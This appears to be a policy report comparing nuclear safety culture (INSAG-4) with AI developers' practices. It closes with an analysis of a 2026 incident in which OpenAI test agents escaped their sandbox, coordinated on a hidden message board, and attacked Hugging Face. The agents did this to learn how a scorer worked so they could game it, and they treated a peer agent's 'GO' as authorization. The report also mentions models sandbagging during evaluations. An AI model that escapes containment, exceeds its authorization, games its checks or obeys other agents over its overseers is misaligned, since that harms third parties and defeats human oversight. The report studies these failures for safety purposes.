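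| Forgoing shortcuts | Nobody trims a test or softens a finding to meet a release date | No direct promise; none of the twelve undertakes not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings |

The frameworks are strongest on release gates, which, like reactor procedures, stop only the dangers that somebody foresaw. The frameworks are therefore weakest at helping companies notice dangers that nobody planned for.

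Hendrycks and colleagues describe an accident at OpenAI during the training of a model meant to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training encouraged the opposite. Overnight the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody halted the run. A release gate would probably have kept this model from the public, but it would not have interrupted the training. Someone had to check the first outputs after the code change, see that they were wrong and stop the run. The accident produced only unpleasant text, but the same lapse could be dangerous with a model that can act on other computers while it trains.

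Promises to pause are also weaker than they first appear. Meta's framework commits it to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a danger that other companies' models already pose may not count. xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down. Anthropic had promised to pause training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3 of its policy, which came out while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their work. They noted that Anthropic explained this change publicly and at length, whereas other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

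These are promises about what the company will do. Like INSAG-4 in 1991, they do not give stop-work authority to an engineer who sees something strange in a training run. NVIDIA's framework comes closest, with risk-management teams that have "the authority and expertise to intervene", but it does not spell out their roles.

### Manheim's objections

In his 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, David Manheim supported building a safety culture in AI but gave several reasons why it would be hard.

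Safety cultures usually depend on agreement about the risks, and Manheim saw little of it in AI. Everyone at a nuclear plant agrees that the core must not melt. Three years after Manheim, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found no stable scientific consensus in AI and attributed this to the pace of change. Under the scheme of Wasil and colleagues, regulators would name the risks and set the limits. That would determine what a company has to prove, but it would not convince a researcher who finds the listed dangers far-fetched, and such a researcher may not look very hard for them. Some of INSAG's behaviours require no agreement about catastrophe. For example, checking a model's outputs after changing its code is useful whatever a researcher believes about catastrophic risks.

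Manheim also doubted that AI had suitable routines for keeping safety in mind. Nuclear workers do this partly through checklists and drills for dangers they could meet on any shift. Manheim argued that most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on other people. The incidents of 2026 have made some of these risks more immediate, but a developer's staff still seldom suffer the harm. Manheim suggested keeping attention on safety in other ways, such as systematic analysis of future risks, audits, and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

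Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, offer a more optimistic answer. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They point out that large technology companies already have safety routines of a sort in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Engineers deliberately cause failures to practise recovering from them. Before starting a project, a team can hold a "premortem", in which people imagine that it has already failed and suggest why. The premortem makes INSAG's question about what can go wrong a regular part of planning and lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

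The main tool of site reliability engineering is the error budget, which is the amount of failure a service is allowed. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the service uses up those minutes, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can often overrule them, but the practice deliberately makes this burdensome and requires a written review afterwards.

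Error budgets work because outages are frequent, are easy to measure, and cost the company money. None of this is true of the risk that a model might help someone make a weapon. Kroll and colleagues accept that the method depends on leaders' commitment, and that outside pressure such as regulation has to take over where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

Another difficulty is that AI companies, according to Manheim, get their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, where speed comes first. Hendrycks and colleagues conceded this and added that such norms are hard to change once established. Manheim wrote that nuclear operators, unlike AI companies, stop everything when there is a safety problem. This overstates the nuclear industry's record, as Davis-Besse shows, but nuclear operators at least have a regulator that can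 order a shutdown.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed structural changes, including a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and at least 30% of research scientists working on safety. Stelling and colleagues found that eight of twelve company frameworks scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

New rules can also make habits worse. In *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, a contributor complains of safety rules that slow work down for no good reason and suggests separating the important rules from those that only protect the organization from blame. INSAG gave similar advice in 2002.

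### How far a model resembles a reactor

Reactor physics is well understood, but AI developers cannot fully explain how their own models work. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded this as a reason for more caution. It also makes it harder to follow two of INSAG's behaviours, understanding each step of the work and recognizing surprises. An operator can learn what each step does to a reactor, but a researcher may not know why a training method works or exactly what to expect.

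A model may also behave differently during a test. The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Nuclear inspectors have to allow for faulty instruments, but not for a reactor that conceals its condition. A careful evaluator of AI models therefore has to question reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

AI systems also change quickly, and Brundage and colleagues warned that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as developers alter a model or give it new tools. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that private technology companies control the systems, that the goals of safety may be ambiguous, and that much of the information is sensitive. It still finds that researchers are fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear-style safety regulation to AI.

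Kroll and colleagues think people exaggerate these differences. They say ordinary software surprises its makers too, and they cite Chernobyl, the *Challenger* explosion and Boeing's 737 MAX crashes as cases in which people ignored or suppressed known hazards under schedule and financial pressure. AI developers are under the same kinds of pressure. This is a good argument for borrowing nuclear lessons about management, but it does not solve the problem of evaluating a system that may be hiding what it can do.

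### Culture as something to install

Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical about the borrowing itself, and warn against treating culture as an operating system that a company can install. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this when they list safety culture as one of several layers of defence, alongside red-teaming and information security, that make up for each other's weaknesses. Kroll and colleagues object that this reasoning depends on failures being random. A rush to release a model could weaken every layer at once, including the culture.

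Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they also wanted staff to internalize safety practices, and that they warned of companies that treat safety as box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues have a better answer, because they want auditors to judge the company as a whole and use what they learn about its culture to decide how far to trust everything else. They too worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise.

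Even a genuine safety culture only makes it acceptable to object. Engineers warned repeatedly against launching *Challenger* in the cold, and managers launched it anyway. According to Kroll and colleagues, a warning changes the outcome only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive, so nobody has to win the argument again under deadline pressure. For an AI developer, this means deciding before a test what result would stop a release and how much risk is too much. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

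## The 2026 incidents at AI developers, set against the three traits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. These agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in.

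Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's conduct comes from its technical report of 26 August and the accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR's remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, so the account of what staff knew relies largely on OpenAI's statements. None of these investigators used INSAG-4, so the comparison with its three traits is this report's interpretation.

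### What staff saw, and when

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. In May, during training, some of them began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Some also found ways onto the internet that OpenAI had not authorized. The table gives OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

| Date | What staff knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the board a month later |
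| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server had crashed, and responders found signs of a takeover at administrator level | They took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Staff did not notice that agents had started a new board, returned to the internet and broken into Hugging Face | The tests went on |
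| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. The company had been unaware of the break-in for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

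OpenAI described its earlier lapses in two ways on the same day. In the technical report, it conceded only a missed opportunity, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it conceded a failure, writing that they "should have".

OpenAI also said that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The team in late May and the responders on 27 June had both seen the board. OpenAI did not explain why the information did not reach those leaders, and said it was still reviewing the practices involved.

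### The earlier warnings

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of a New York Times story of 29 September, which reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident. They feared that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no additional security protocols followed. The Times had seen the messages, so the exchange is better supported than the employees' account of what happened afterwards.

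If the Times is right, OpenAI's executives did the reverse of what INSAG-4 wanted from managers, which was to warn staff against haste.

OpenAI's own account supports the substance of what the employees said. OpenAI wrote that before the incident it had invested substantially in monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These monitors covered many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the agents escaped. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

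AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that colleagues had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The story followed OpenAI's discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room. These accounts are evidence about security in general and do not show that anyone in 2022 foresaw what agents would do.

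### Who questioned, who could have stopped, and who was told

OpenAI's staff did plenty of questioning. Two employees asked whether anyone was watching the tests. In late May, a team noticed that agents were doing something forbidden. On 27 June, responders asked what had caused the alert and found the right answer.

INSAG's last four questions, about what could go wrong and what the consequences could be, seem to have gone unanswered. An agent that gets onto the internet to look for a missing file can also do so during a hacking test, when it has been told to break into things. The test may have made this harder to see, because a security alert can look like a sign that the test is working when the test consists of attacking software.

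The rigorous and prudent approach failed most clearly on 27 June. The responders were dealing with a confirmed surprise and had people on call to advise them, but the run continued. On 5 July, staff stopped the tests and repaired the damage, and the next day they told the server software's maker about the flaw they had found. But they restarted the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents got back on the internet through other weaknesses. The Davis-Besse plant had blamed its corroded reactor lid partly on repairs that dealt with symptoms instead of causes. Similarly, OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but its agents still tended to look for others whenever they got stuck.

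Communication was the weakest of the three traits. The leaders who allowed the tests to resume might have asked harder questions if they had known that agents in separate tests were sharing what they learned. They could only have heard this from the team in May or the responders in June.

Some of the blame belongs to individuals. The advice on 27 June was poor, even allowing for hindsight, because the agents had already crossed a boundary OpenAI had set. But most of the evidence points to the framework managers had built. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Managers at a nuclear plant would have settled those points before the work began. OpenAI also observed that agents' behaviour did not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. People who find something that fits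 neither may reasonably be unsure whom to call.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts favour a simpler explanation, namely that basic cyber controls could have prevented many such incidents. Culture would still matter if they are right, because somebody has to decide that a test needs those controls and that a release can wait for them. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were both insufficient controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

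### Whether the traits apply to agents

INSAG wrote the traits for people, but agents now do much of the work at an AI developer. At OpenAI, it was the agents that went ahead with the attack.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They could already produce the test's answers without solving the problems, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how that scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

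According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but put its goal first. Another paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. A different agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorization and continued.

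That agent had shown a questioning attitude. It had stopped, thought and waited for guidance, as INSAG's list recommends. But the guidance came from another agent, which had no authority to give it. The agents also communicated a great deal, which made the attack possible. The traits protect people only when questions and information reach somebody responsible for safety. INSAG could assume that they would in a control room.

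A small minority of agents refused. They called the activity unethical and left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI staff learned of the activity from a security alert on 19 July, not from the refusals.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it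 found no attempt at concealment.

Alertness for the unexpected failed here in the same way it failed at Chernobyl. The Chernobyl crew started the extra pumps as planned, although the reactor was not at the power the plan assumed. Anthropic's models also had an instruction that rested on a false assumption, and they had evidence that it was false. The people who set up the tests made the original mistake, but a careful worker would have stopped to check.

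Unlike a worker, an agent gets its habits from the rewards used in training. OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack to be highly persistent, and later found that its training had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. The test then gave the agents many occasions to persist, since its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. INSAG told managers not to reward output that comes at the expense of safety, and that advice applies at least as strongly to the rewards used in training.

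OpenAI is changing what it rewards, so that agents will get credit for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In effect, this trains them in part of the rigorous and prudent approach. It may work, but developers will find it hard to verify that it has. The agents in this incident put great effort into making their cheating look legitimate to a scorer, and an agent could also learn to look careful only where it expects to be checked. People therefore still need to watch the agents and be able to stop them.

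### New powers to stop and to report

OpenAI has given some staff a form of stop-work authority. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Like the NRC's rule on prudence, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, the rule would have stopped the run, since the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. The rule is less helpful to people who notice something odd without an alert, as the team did in late May. OpenAI says its new protocol will also cover what employees detect, but the power to stop a run belongs to the people it pages.

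On 16 September, OpenAI announced a process for disclosing incidents, along with six new cases. Any employee may flag an incident for review. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, although legal and security obligations can delay the details. Fried and Sabin report that employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

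INSAG-4 asked research organizations what the appeal route was if a first warning had no effect. OpenAI now has such a route, but its weakness is that appeals end with senior leaders. According to the Times, the two employees who wrote about monitoring had gone straight to top executives, and it did not help. The route is also for appeals about what the company publishes, not about whether a test goes ahead.

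### Three dismissals

The new process depends on staff feeling safe using it. Two weeks later, at the start of October, OpenAI gave them reason to question whether it was safe to use when it dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

The two sides disagree about why:

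- Balesni reports being told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the dismissals pretextual.
- Korbak reports being told, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.
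- OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations.

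Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may have good grounds for dismissing people who mishandle confidential material, including people who work on safety. But colleagues deciding whether to report a problem know no more than outsiders do. The three wrote in a joint letter that current employees were afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but INSAG had the same concern when it warned managers never to discipline people in a way that encourages concealment. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting an independent reviewer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion that omits personal details.

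### Layers, self-regulation and learning by release

Outsiders have proposed larger remedies from the nuclear industry. In an October 2026 essay, David Robinson called for nuclear-style layers of safeguards. OpenAI accepts the principle in its technical report, which says that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

The layers are hard to keep independent. In the ExploitGym runs, the agents had neither the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products nor the monitors that read their reasoning, so little was left to stop them once they got through the isolated environment. This supports Kroll and colleagues' objection that the pressures on a company can weaken all of its defences at once. Adding layers helps only if a single manager facing a deadline cannot leave out several of them.

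Akhil Bhardwaj has argued for nuclear-style self-regulation. American nuclear operators regulate themselves partly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from one company to evaluate another's plants. AI developers could do the same, and they know far more about one another's problems than most officials do. But INPO works alongside a regulator that can order a plant to shut down, and American AI developers have no equivalent regulator.

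METR's investigation shows what can happen when inspectors come only by invitation. OpenAI set the dates, and the two organizations agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed. Everything else was out of scope, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR said the removals did not affect its conclusions, and it praised OpenAI's openness. It also acknowledged that it knew while drafting that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of its decisions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about future invitations.

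OpenAI has long defended another way of making AI safe, called iterative deployment, in which it releases models step by step and learns from how people use them. It set out this approach in a 2025 post on safety and alignment. Fortune (2025) reported an objection from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who later led the auditing plan of January 2026. He thought the post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would place the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, the opposite of the NRC's rule and OpenAI's own 30-minute rule.

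OpenAI's approach has some merit, since nobody can foresee every hazard and nuclear operators also learn from experience. The incident provides some evidence for it. OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. The company had built these protections for its customers but had not applied them to its own tests.

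But iterative deployment offers little protection against an accident that happens before release. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a cautious release could not have limited the harm. For models like this, OpenAI has to learn from what its staff notice during training and testing. In late May, staff noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, and OpenAI could have learned from that before the agents harmed another company.
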